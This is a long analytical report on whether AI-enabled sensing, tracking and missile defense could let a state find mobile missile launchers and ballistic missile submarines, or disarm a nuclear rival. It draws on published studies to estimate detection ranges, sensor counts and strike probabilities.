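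Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 that cost $5 to $10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that small radars like these survey the ground at about a hundredth of the rate of the ones in the 2007 study. By that crude measure, 2,100 of them would match the 21 large satellites and cost roughly $10 to $21 billion to build. For comparison, SpaceX had more than 5,800 working communication satellites in orbit by April 2024. The measure somewhat overstates what small radars can do, since detecting slow vehicles takes either large antennas or even more satellites. Still, Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

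South Korea has completed a much smaller system of five satellites for watching North Korea, four with radar and one with optical and infrared cameras. According to United24 Media's *South Korea Launches Final Spy Satellite to Track North Korea 24/7*, the defense ministry says the system can detect and track possible provocations at two-hour intervals. The system will support "Kill Chain", South Korea's plan for preemptive strikes.

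That official figure is a reason for caution about bolder claims. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets*, a trade-press commentary, describes radar, cameras and AI together as offering "constant almost real-time global surveillance". A launcher averaging 30 kilometers per hour can travel 60 kilometers in two hours.

### Telling a launcher from a truck

A radar satellite may show only that a moving vehicle is about the size of a truck. Lieber and Press argue that this could sometimes be enough information for a strike. If North Korea had already used nuclear weapons and a large vehicle appeared near one of its missile garrisons, the United States might attack without checking further. It would presumably require less certainty to use a conventional weapon than a nuclear one.

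In most other situations the attacker needs to identify what it sees, and image-recognition software is most useful for this. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to pick out targets in drone video from Iraq and Syria. Fetter and Sankaran also describe an American research effort to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile. People could never examine that much material in time.

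Software that searches for mobile launchers can produce mostly false alarms because ordinary trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 trucks are launchers, and the software recognizes 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes only 1 percent of the ordinary trucks for launchers. It will flag 99 launchers and 999 ordinary trucks, so about nine in ten alarms will be false. To reduce the false alarms to ten, it would have to misjudge only one ordinary truck in 10,000.

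Software can also overestimate its own accuracy. The US Air Force trained a target-recognition program on sensor data showing a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from nearly overhead. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 percent. Recognition software has improved a great deal since that result became public in 2021. But an attacker still has few pictures of how launchers will look in a war, because the country that owns them may never rehearse all its concealment measures in peacetime.

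Some disguises would defeat any camera. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM whose launcher looked like a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite picture, an attacker could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary trucks on Soviet highways without some other clue, such as having watched it leave a missile base. Decoys and inputs designed to fool recognition software make identification even harder.

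### Keeping track and passing on the location

The political scientist Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that knowing where a mobile launcher is at one moment does not make a strike possible. The attacker has to track all the launchers across a large country at once, send their positions to its weapons and fire, and by then the launchers have moved.

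Horowitz also presents the opposing case, that drones could watch launchers persistently and algorithms could combine several sources of data quickly enough to track them in near real time. He thinks a plan to track and strike launchers in real time puts a lot of trust in uncertain technology, especially against an enemy that is trying to hide. His two cases are compatible if they describe different countries, because tracking a launcher and quickly striking it is much easier to imagine where the attacker's drones and missiles are already close.

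AI should make it easier to pass the tracking of a vehicle from one sensor to the next, for example when a satellite drops below the horizon. But an attacker has to track all the launchers at once. If each of 50 launchers is in view 90 percent of the time, and the gaps are unrelated, the attacker sees all 50 at the same moment only 0.5 percent of the time. With each in view 99 percent of the time, that rises to about 60 percent.

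Radio transmissions may also reveal a launcher's location, because several satellites can locate a transmitter by triangulation. Crews can counter this by keeping transmissions very short or by communicating over landlines or lasers.

### How many weapons does one launcher require?

Geist and Lohn report a RAND model of tracking and targeting based on unpublished work by their colleagues Brien Alkire and Jim Powers. The model accounts for limits in sensing and image processing, the weapon's speed, and its radius of effect, the distance within which it destroys a launcher. A chart of the results shows the minimum number of weapons needed to cover the target, from one to more than 20, for flight times of up to 30 minutes after the weapon's last update on the launcher's position and radii of effect of up to 5 kilometers.

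In the model, destroying one launcher after a ten-minute flight takes three W88 warheads or five of the smaller W76s. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could also destroy it. Conventional weapons, such as short-range army missiles and guided bombs, become realistic only when they arrive within a few minutes. RAND reports these results even when the attacker knows exactly where the launcher was at the time of firing.

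A simple calculation shows why the delay matters so much. A launcher that has driven for time *t* at speed *v* can be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*. A weapon with radius of effect *R* covers a circle of radius *R*. Dividing the first area by the second gives the smallest number of weapons that could cover every possible position:

N ≥ (vt/R)²

If the launcher has to stay on one straight road, the minimum falls to *vt/R*. The table assumes a speed of 30 kilometers per hour and a radius of effect of 3 kilometers, and results are rounded up.

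| Minutes since the last known position | Distance the launcher can cover | Minimum weapons, one road | Minimum weapons, any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 km | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 km | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 km | 4 | 12 |
| 30 | 15 km | 5 | 25 |
| 40 | 20 km | 7 | 45 |

The last column is a lower bound because circles cannot cover a larger circle without overlapping. The attacker needs six weapons instead of three in the ten-minute case, and more than 30 in the 30-minute case. Geist and Lohn do not give the launcher speed they used for their own figures. Three warheads would be enough against a launcher that can move 5 kilometers in any direction only if each had a radius of effect of at least 4.3 kilometers.

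Fetter and Sankaran make similar estimates. They put the flight time of ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes and estimate that an attacker would need between several and a dozen nuclear warheads to destroy a launcher on a single road. Destroying a launcher that can use several roads, or leave them after a warning, would take at least several dozen.

The same formula can be used to estimate the effect of faster analysis. Suppose people take ten minutes to find a launcher in the data and order a strike, and the missile takes another 20 to arrive. The total delay is 30 minutes, and the strike requires at least 25 weapons per launcher. If AI cut the ten minutes to nothing, the minimum would fall to 12, but 100 launchers would still require 1,200 warheads. In 2016, the United States had 1,152 W76 and W88 warheads for its submarine missiles, according to figures that Lieber and Press cite.

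### Shortening the flight

To do much better, the attacker has to reduce the time between the last update and the explosion, for example by firing from closer range. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers per hour covers about 130 kilometers in ten minutes, so RAND's figure of one or two cruise missiles per launcher depends on ships, aircraft or ground launchers being close to the target. Fetter and Sankaran write that cruise missiles fired from aircraft or submarines would take hours to reach strategic targets inside Russia or China. Moving weapons closer would also alarm the other side, which is why Geist and Lohn suggest agreements to keep them at a distance.

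The attacker could instead send new coordinates to a missile in flight. RAND's chart shows the Minuteman III both with and without such an update. The United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability because it worries that an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Updates would also help only until the missile releases its warheads, about ten minutes after launch, because the warheads cannot maneuver after that. On a 25-minute flight, this would leave 15 minutes without correction. At the speed and radius in the table, updates until release would reduce the minimum from 18 weapons to 7.

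A warhead that can steer during its descent would remove more of the delay. The United States deployed one in the 1980s on the Pershing II, a medium-range missile, to improve its accuracy. To hit a moving launcher, such a warhead would need either updates on the launcher's position late in its flight or a sensor and software that could recognize the launcher on their own. Geist and Lohn say that substantially cutting the number of weapons needed would take "extremely sophisticated terminal guidance". Of the uses of AI in this chain, recognition aboard the weapon would reduce that number most, because it works in the last minutes of flight instead of the minutes before launch.

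Delay between finding a launcher and striking it matters even more for conventional weapons. If a bomb can destroy a launcher only within 50 meters, a one-minute delay means the attacker needs at least 100 bombs, unless the launcher has stopped or the bomb can follow it. An armed drone overhead could both find and strike the launcher, but it has to survive over enemy territory until the order comes.

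### Confirming the result

After a strike, the attacker has to find out which launchers are left. American satellites carry sensors that record where a nuclear explosion happens and how powerful it is. They can confirm that a warhead went off in the right place but not that a launcher was there. The attacker needs new radar or drone images to check that. AI could compare images from before and after the strike within seconds of receiving them, but the new images may not arrive for some time, and surviving crews can fire while the attacker waits. The comparison also cannot reveal a launcher that the attacker never knew about.

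### Watching North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press modeled an American-led operation against a small force of North Korean nuclear launchers. They assumed that the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some disperse in a war. They mapped North Korea's roads and used geographical software to calculate which stretches a sensor could see past the mountains.

| Sensors | Share of roads visible | Conditions |
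|---|---|---|
| A radar satellite on a usable pass | 90% on average | Gaps between passes |
| Four drones outside the country | 54% | Continuous orbits 80 km from North Korean territory |
| Four stealthy drones inside the country | 84% | Another sensor has already detected the vehicle, and a drone has five minutes to get into position |
| Both sets of drones | 97% | The conditions for both |

Each radar satellite makes about 2.5 usable passes a day. Lieber and Press counted 20 military and intelligence radar satellites, six of them American and the rest German, Italian, Japanese and Israeli. If all these countries shared their data during a war, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes. The six American satellites alone would leave an average gap of about an hour and a half. A North Korean crew that knew the orbits might be able to drive from one shelter to the next even in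 24 minutes, though Lieber and Press note that this leaves little room for error. Under the table's assumptions about speed and radius, a 24-minute gap requires at least 16 weapons, even without counting flight time.

The satellite figures rest partly on an extrapolation from ships to trucks. Lieber and Press assume that one radar can search a strip 150 kilometers wide for moving trucks. Their evidence is a 2015 study that used RADARSAT-2 to follow ships at sea over strips of that width. A co-author of the study told them the method should also work for trucks on land.

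The 97 percent is a share of roads, not of launchers that the United States would find. It includes roads that only the inner drones can see, where a drone could get a look within five minutes of a tip from another sensor. Keeping four of these drones in position would take at least 12 aircraft, before any losses to air defenses. The figure also doesn't cover launchers in shelters, since they are not on roads. Even if each launcher had a 97 percent chance of being seen, six out of 200 would escape on average.

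North Korea's force is now about that big. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range ballistic missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and reports preparations to build substantially more. An attacker who could not tell which launchers held nuclear warheads would have to target them all.

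Geography helps North Korea too. Yang writes in *A Quick Look at North Korea*, a South Korean newspaper column, that apart from satellites, South Korea's sensors reach only as far as a line between the cities of Nampo and Hamhung. Lieber and Press's outer drones also miss the mountainous interior. Still, of the countries discussed here, North Korea offers an attacker the best conditions, because it is small and American and South Korean weapons are close enough to arrive within minutes. Destroying many of its launchers looks feasible, but destroying every one would be much harder.

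### Why Russia and China are harder

Russia and China are larger than North Korea and have different terrain, bigger arsenals and more modern air defenses, so Lieber and Press do not apply their results directly to either country. They think better sensors are making the Russian and Chinese arsenals more vulnerable too, but more slowly.

Distance alone would change the result for China or Russia. The outer drones in the North Korean study could see 240 kilometers, which would cover only the edges of either country. The inner drones would have to fly much farther through better defenses. Most of the attacking missiles would take 20 minutes or more to arrive, and with flight times that long, destroying a launcher that can move in any direction requires at least a dozen weapons. Both countries are also improving their anti-satellite weapons, although hundreds of small satellites would be harder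 to disable than a few large ones.

The size of the missile force matters because the attacker must destroy nearly every launcher. Suppose China has dispersed 100 launchers. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, ten survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about three in 100,000. At 97 percent, three survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is 5 percent. Even at 99 percent, that chance is only 37 percent. Strategists disagree about whether a few surviving silos would deter an attack, and the same question applies to one or three surviving launchers.

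These figures are based on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is the assumption an attacker would most like to undermine. According to Lieber and Press, who draw on the Chinese scholars Wu Riqiang and Li Bin, China appears to plan to move its missiles in a nuclear crisis from their peacetime garrisons to remote protective sites. If an attacker has already identified those sites, many launchers become vulnerable together once they arrive, and the attacker would have to hit moving targets only while launchers are in transit.

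AI image analysis may matter more for this peacetime work than for chasing missiles during a war. Software can search years of satellite images for new tunnels, widened roads and repeated exercises, with months rather than minutes to correct mistakes. Lieber and Press rate radar satellites highly for this work because the satellites can image the same places over and over.

Surveillance can also reveal when launchers are about to leave their bases. The Soviet Union sent armed launchers on patrol in peacetime, but most other states with mobile nuclear missiles seem to keep them in hardened shelters, even during crises. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state that cannot track launchers continuously may still notice preparations to disperse them. If it believes war is coming, it then has a reason to strike before they scatter. An owner that suspects it is being watched has a reason to send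 its launchers out at the first sign of trouble.

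## Could AI make missile submarines findable?

A satellite can photograph a missile launcher on a road, but it cannot see a submarine moving slowly at depth. Hardly any daylight gets more than a couple of hundred meters down, and radio waves fade even sooner, so radar does not work underwater. Sound carries well, but a modern missile submarine makes less than a millionth of the noise of the first ones, according to *See-through seas* (2022), an article in The Economist. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states plan on the assumption that a first strike might destroy their land-based forces but not their submarines.

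AI can help navies find missile submarines, mainly by picking faint sounds out of noise. Published research suggests this will extend detection ranges gradually. That could matter in a narrow strait, but the open Atlantic is so large that even much better sensors would cover very little of it.

### How navies hunt submarines

Passive sonar picks up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener's position, but it gives only the direction of the sound, so the hunter has to maneuver or combine readings from several listeners to work out the distance. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines are now so hard to detect that they occasionally run into each other. In 2009, the British ballistic missile submarine HMS Vanguard collided with a French one, Le Triomphant, in the Atlantic.

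Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, which works even against a silent target. However, a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sender can detect the echo, so it can steer clear. Navies can partly solve this by placing silent receivers far from the transmitter.

A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting at 6 kilometers what today's instruments detect at 1 kilometer would take an instrument 216 times as sensitive. Some people claim a 6-kilometer range for new quantum sensors, but Stefanick points out that decoys would very easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

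Finally, a submarine's wake can spread to the surface, where radar satellites might detect it. In Chinese simulations, as in earlier American work, the chance of detection dropped dramatically when the wind was strong or the submarine was slow or deep, and SSBNs patrol both slowly and at depth.

Stefanick collects estimates of how far these methods reach:

| Method | Approximate range | Conditions |
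|---|---|---|
| Long seabed array, passive | 5–63 km | Slow submarine, Miyako Strait |
| Long seabed array, passive | 50–90 km | Fast submarine, Miyako Strait |
| Array towed by a ship, passive | 1–6 km | Slow submarine, Miyako Strait |
| Array towed by a ship, passive | 3–49 km | Fast submarine, Miyako Strait |
| Active sonar at 10 kHz | 3.5–5 km, sometimes more | Yellow Sea, depending on season and depth |
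| Magnetic sensor | About 1 km | |
| Electric-field sensor | Tens of meters | |

The passive ranges come from a 2021 Chinese naval study that calculated how well American equipment would detect Chinese submarines in the strait between Okinawa and Miyako. The calculations used the sonar's specifications and a model of how sound travels in the strait, not measurements of real detections.

Detection ranges vary so much because ocean conditions vary. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can make a sound arrive 100 to 1,000 times weaker. Background noise in the deep central South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Stefanick writes that such variations can reduce detection range more than decades of work on making submarines quieter have.

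### Trailing from port and waiting at chokepoints

A navy that follows a submarine from port does not have to search for it. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, from the American defense think tank CSBA, reports that US forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, ready to attack them. Lieber and Press write in their Belfer Center summary that US forces at times trailed every Soviet SSBN at sea. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

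The Americans could do this because their attack submarines were much quieter than the boats they followed. That advantage began to shrink in the mid-1970s, after the Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring how easy its submarines were to detect and then acquired quieting technology. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead over Russia or China. A navy can also "delouse" its own submarine by searching behind it for followers as it leaves port, which takes little effort because any follower has to be close.

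The other way to avoid searching a whole ocean is to wait where submarines have to pass. Since the 1980s the United States has used arrays of underwater microphones, tethered to the seabed at a depth where the sound of a submarine passing overhead stands out from the noise. They cover chokepoints such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom and the entrances to the Philippine Sea. Owen Cote, a submarine specialist at MIT, told The Economist that these arrays were still the only truly effective way to detect a very quiet submarine. Their range is too short to cover an ocean basin, and once they detect a submarine, ships, aircraft or other submarines still have to pursue it.

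### How many sensors would it take?

If each sensor detects a submarine within a distance *r*, it covers a circle of area πr². Covering an area *A* therefore takes at least

N = A / (πr²)

sensors. A single line across a strait of width *W* takes only W / (2r). The table applies both formulas, using the 250-kilometer width of the Miyako Strait.

| Detection range | Sensors for 1 million km² | Sensors across a 250 km strait |
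|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 3,200 | 13 |
| 5 km | 12,700 | 25 |
| 1 km | 318,000 | 125 |
| 0.5 km | 1.27 million | 250 |

The area figures are minimums, because circles leave gaps unless they overlap. Closing the gaps raises the 10-kilometer figure to about 3,850. Real barriers would also need more than one line to cope with failures and missed detections.

John Gower, who was responsible until 2014 for the annual report on the vulnerability of Britain's nuclear deterrent, made a similar calculation in BASIC's *Concerning SSBN Vulnerability* (2016). He assumed a detection range of 1 kilometer, which he called generous against a modern British or American SSBN. At that range, covering the open North Atlantic and Norwegian Sea would take nearly 5 million underwater drones. Fewer would be needed if the drones were mobile, but he doubted that any workable plan would need less than high tens of thousands.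 Covering the chokepoints on either side of Ireland would take several hundred drones, or about a thousand at a more realistic range of 500 meters.

Stefanick calculated how long ten crewed American attack submarines would take to search 3 million square kilometers of defended water for five Russian or Chinese SSBNs. He assumed that each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometers per hour and detects everything within 10 kilometers, with no false alarms. He also assumed that the Americans know which fifth of the area each SSBN is in and that the defenders don't interfere. Even so, one complete sweep would take 63 days.

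A sweep is enough only if the SSBNs stay still. If they move, one can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, and the chance of having found it by time *t* is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

where *T* is the time for one sweep. Reaching 95 percent takes about three sweeps, or roughly 180 days. If better software doubled the detection range, it would halve these times to about a month for a sweep and three months for a 95 percent chance of finding a given boat.

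American SSBNs have far more room to hide. Ten enemy submarines searching 10 million square kilometers at the same speed, with Gower's 1-kilometer range, would need nearly six years to complete a single sweep.

### What AI can and cannot improve

AI is most useful for recognizing faint signals. When sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so software that can recognize a signal a quarter as strong doubles the detection range and cuts the number of sensors needed to cover an area by three-quarters. The hundredfold seasonal change in noise in the South China Sea could easily outweigh this improvement.

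Software that responds to fainter signals also tends to raise more false alarms. A network of 3,200 sensors that each made one decision a minute would make 4.6 million decisions a day. If one decision in a million were a false alarm, the navy would have about five to investigate each day, but at one in 10,000 it would have about 460. False alarms can also line up by chance to look like a submarine's path. Stefanick writes that tracking software can fail above a certain density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power.

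Combining many sensors should help to weed out these errors. David Stupples argues, Asia Times reports, that AI could merge weak clues from different sources, work without tiring and learn to predict where submarines will go. Combining sensors works best with their raw recordings, but these are hard to gather in one place. Sensors that stay underwater must send them through cables or acoustic modems, and the modems are slow and short-ranged. AI aboard each sensor could reduce the recordings to brief reports, but this would discard some of the faint evidence that makes combining sensors worthwhile.

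AI can also plan searches. Finabel (2026), a European army cooperation body, says analysts usually simulate many paths a submarine might have taken and adjust the probability of each as new signals come in. Horowitz mentions a US Navy research effort, Task Force Ocean, that sought to outperform people at tracking by using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Better planning saves time on each search, but it requires an initial clue or a reliable idea of how the enemy's captains behave.

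Uncrewed vehicles need AI to steer themselves. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA produced Sea Hunter, a prototype surface vessel designed to follow a submarine for thousands of kilometers without a crew. A surface vessel can refuel and communicate fairly easily, but it is easy to see and attack. Underwater drones are harder to spot but run out of energy. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large one with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers per hour, which would take about 12 days. At 19 kilometers per hour it would last only about 30 hours, while missile submarines can stay at sea for months.

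Drones could take turns following a submarine, but the next one would have to be nearby wherever the submarine went. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometers, though signals that carry that far are probably too loud to be secret. At that range, keeping a drone within reach everywhere in a 10-million-square-kilometer patrol area would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or repair. Small nuclear reactors would solve the drones' energy problem, but he expects that such a drone would cost nearly as much as a crewed submarine.

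Defenders can use all of these tools too, and can do so close to home with cables, air cover and loud active sonar. If a defender detects intruding submarines at three times the rate at which the intruders detect SSBNs, it has a 75 percent chance of detecting an intruder before that intruder detects an SSBN. Defenders can also add decoys. Russia has advertised the Surrogat, an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 kilometers.

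### What recent research has tested

Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026) is the broadest recent review. Of the technologies most often said to expose SSBNs, he found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection. He called these improvements evolutionary and thought a threat to SSBNs highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained that quantum sensors do not address what limits detection today, and that detection from space or by laser would require implausible technical advances. He based his judgment of AI on unclassified research, so a secret breakthrough could change it.

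Individual experiments are still far from a system that could hunt an SSBN. In *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection*, Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2025) trained networks to estimate a target's direction and distance separately, then combined the results. They report good performance under difficult conditions, but write that the shortage of underwater recordings makes training hard. They propose using simulated data and transfer learning, which adapts a network trained on other data. A navy hunting enemy SSBNs would have the same problem, since it may have few recordings of the newest boats.

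*From Signals to Evidence* (2026) applies language models to passive sonar. The model receives a 120-second recording and must report whether a target is present and, if so, physical attributes such as its direction and distance. In one example, the target is 25 kilometers away and its signal is as strong as the background noise. A slow submarine would probably be much fainter at that distance, because the Chinese study put the range at which a towed array can detect one at 1 to 6 kilometers.

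Chinese trials have attracted more attention, but press accounts of them are weak evidence that anyone can find an SSBN. *China's test flight of a giant coil array* (Chen, 2026) reports on an airborne electromagnetic system for hunting submarines. Such systems send out magnetic pulses and measure the response from currents the pulses create in metal, so the signal weakens on the way down and again on the way back. A test flight shows that an aircraft can carry the equipment, which is much easier than detecting a submarine at patrol depth. The Star's *China tests powerful AI that could one day be used on submarines* (2026) describes deep-sea trials in the Philippine Basin, but an AI for use aboard submarines may not be able to find them.

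China is also building a network of sensors from the seabed to space called "Transparent Ocean", according to Graham and Singer in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. During an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared ocean data and tracks in real time. Sharing data quickly would help with tracking, but leaving deep-diving submarines nowhere to hide is only a goal stated by Chinese state media.

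### Will the oceans become transparent?

In the best-known prediction, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a panel at the Australian National University concluded that in most circumstances the oceans are at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s. The panel considered many kinds of sensors improving together, and submarines that governments are ordering now and will still be using then. Ingram (2016), in *Will Trident still work in the future?*, made a similar case about Britain's SSBNs, citing better active sonar, underwater communication and swarming drones.

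This side can cite a 2016 exercise in which small solar-powered surface drones called Wave Gliders detected and tracked a Royal Navy submarine. An American company that has tested larger surface drones with the US Navy says a fleet of them towing sonar arrays could cover millions of square kilometers for a fraction of the cost of one frigate. If that is true, the numbers in the table above are less daunting. But the company sells such systems, and arrays towed at the surface may have a short range against a slow, deep submarine.

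Sceptics reply that sensor range has not improved nearly enough. Gates (2016) argued in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?* that few sensors small enough for drones could detect a deeply submerged submarine, so even many drones would have a negligible chance of finding one in such a large area. Horowitz adds that drones would have to be quiet and long-lasting as well as numerous, which depends more on batteries and miniaturization than on AI. Gower recalled that in each of the previous four decades somebody had confidently predicted transparent oceans within ten years.

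Part of the disagreement is about dates. Stefanick defends SSBNs for "the next 20 years and beyond", while the Australian panel's forecast is for the 2050s, so both could be right. Sanchez's conclusion is harder to reconcile with the panel's. His review is newer and covers the physics of each sensor, which makes it the better guide to existing technologies, but it can't account for sensors that haven't been invented yet.

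Secrecy is a more serious problem for the sceptics. Gower had access to classified assessments and said that nothing in drone technology worried him when he left his post, but he could not publish the evidence. The Soviet Union presumably overestimated how safe its submarines were until its spies reported otherwise. An outsider in 1970 who relied on published research might well have made the same mistake.

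### Whose submarines are at risk?

Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, argues that how easily missile submarines can be found depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. American SSBNs are the most likely to stay hidden. They are probably the quietest in the world and can reach tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean directly, and no rival has a comparable network of listening posts near their routes.

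British SSBNs are also very quiet, but they have to pass either north or south of Ireland to reach deep water. The Soviet Union stationed spy ships and submarines near both routes during the Cold War but, according to Gower, failed to detect the SSBNs. Drones make another attempt cheaper. In October 2020 an unmarked Wave Glider washed up on the Scottish island of Tiree, near one of the two routes, though its owner and purpose are unknown. Gower suggested that Britain could send a few trawlers to sweep up a barrier of drones in their nets.

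France's SSBNs sail from a single base in Brittany, so an enemy knows where to start looking, although they reach the Atlantic without passing through a strait like those around Ireland. Britain and France each have only four SSBNs and normally keep at least one at sea. An enemy that found one British or French boat might have found every boat that country had on patrol, whereas the United States would still have others hidden.

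Russia and China protect their SSBNs differently, by keeping many of them in "bastions", areas of sea near home that their own ships, aircraft and mines can defend. This makes the search area smaller but much more dangerous for the hunter. It also ties down warships, so both countries have a reason to use drones and seabed sensors as guards.

China has the hardest geography. To get within range of most of the United States, its submarines have traditionally had to leave through straits that the United States and Japan monitor with sensors. The Diplomat's *Why China's SSBN Force Will Fall Short for the Foreseeable Future* (2019), which summarizes Cote's analysis, concludes that they cannot reliably do this without being tracked, and that China has no way to monitor American submarines in return. The Chinese study's estimates partly support this. If a seabed array can detect a slow submarine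 at 30 kilometers, five arrays would span the Miyako Strait. At 5 kilometers it would take 25, and jamming the arrays or cutting their cables would open gaps.

*China's deep difficulty* (2025), published in an Australian think tank's outlet, The Strategist, says that no other country's submarines are nearly as quiet as those of the United States. But a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began.

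## Would a large lead in AI let one state disarm another?

To disarm a major nuclear rival, a state would have to attack its silos, mobile launchers and submarines at nearly the same time, because destroying one kind of force leaves the others intact. It would also have to delay the order to retaliate and shoot down whatever the surviving forces fired.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a state with a large enough lead in AI could disarm a rival by the mid-2030s, because AI would make the necessary satellites, missiles and interceptors cheap. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, disagree, and told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in an interview that second-strike capabilities would probably survive. Their position is stronger when the rival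 is a large nuclear power, because the attack would have to be almost perfect and the rival would have years to notice much of the preparation.

### How close to perfect must the attack be?

Suppose the rival has 300 weapons with one warhead each, all in different places, and the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*³⁰⁰. If the attacker also has a missile defense that stops 80 percent of the warheads fired at it, the chance that nothing lands is

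(1 − 0.2 × (1 − *p*))³⁰⁰

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that nothing lands, with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million | 5% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 94% |

An attack that works 99 percent of the time against each target almost always leaves at least one target intact. Adding the defense raises the chance of escaping all retaliation to only 55 percent. The defense helps as much as improving the attack from 95 to 99 percent.

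A missile defense that could not stop a full Russian attack might still matter if it could stop the missiles Russia had left to fire after a first strike against it. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. But they note that some experts want defenses against smaller attacks, such as this kind of "ragged retaliation".

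Even a weakened, poorly coordinated retaliation could be large, because many warheads can survive together on one submarine. A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. A defense that stopped 80 percent of them would let about 20 through. To have a 50 percent chance of stopping all 100, it would need a 99.3 percent chance of stopping each one.

As with the silos, one shared failure could invalidate these estimates. The rival might learn of the plan and scatter its launchers, or it might have a decoy that fools the attacker's recognition software everywhere. Suppose such a failure has a 5 percent chance of happening and would leave half the targets intact. At 99.9 percent per target, the chance that none survives drops only from 74 to 70 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that 150 weapons survive, and about 30 of their warheads would get through the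 defense.

The attacker would also struggle to know which row of the table applied to it. To be 95 percent confident, from tests alone, that a method works at least 99.9 percent of the time, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse all of them together against the real target. Better AI would improve the simulations, but they would still rest on assumptions about a rival that is hiding the relevant facts. Fearon contrasts such a strike with running a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but operates every day.

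### What could AI add to missile defense?

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental missiles. According to Pimpale's earlier essay, each has about a 55 percent chance of hitting an incoming warhead. Firing four at each warhead would raise that to 96 percent if their misses are independent, but the 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be 63 percent. These estimates may be too high. Lamb and Grego write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over about seven decades without showing that it can intercept one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

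These interceptors strike in midcourse, the 20 minutes or so that a warhead spends in space. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI might be able to tell them apart by combining small differences in their radar and heat signatures.

If 20 warheads arrive with 200 decoys, a defense that cannot tell them apart has to shoot at all 220 objects. Software that dismisses 90 percent of the decoys would cut the number of targets to about 40. But if it also dismisses 5 percent of the warheads, the defense will let an average of one warhead through without shooting at it.

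Winter-Levy doubts that such software would have good training data. Rivals have good reason to hide what their decoys look like, and they could stage misleading missile tests when they expect to be watched. Pimpale's answer is a laser that burns a little material off the surface of each object. The puff of vapor would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. American researchers studied this method in the 1980s. It tests an object's mass directly, so the defender does not have to know in advance what the decoys look like.

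AI could also make interceptors cheaper. Pimpale estimates that automating the design work would cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. Its silo costs another $21 million, mostly for materials and manual labor, so he suggests keeping many interceptors together. Each interceptor could carry dozens of small kill vehicles, which steer into the warheads.

If each kill vehicle has a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead and misses are unrelated, firing 12 at each of 100 warheads would stop all of them 99 percent of the time. That would take 1,200 kill vehicles, which is not an absurd number. But misses can be related. If one kill vehicle misses because its sensor has locked onto a decoy, the next 11 will probably do the same.

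### Golden Dome

A missile is easier to attack in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, because its engine is bright and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But an interceptor must be close enough to reach it in that time. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away.

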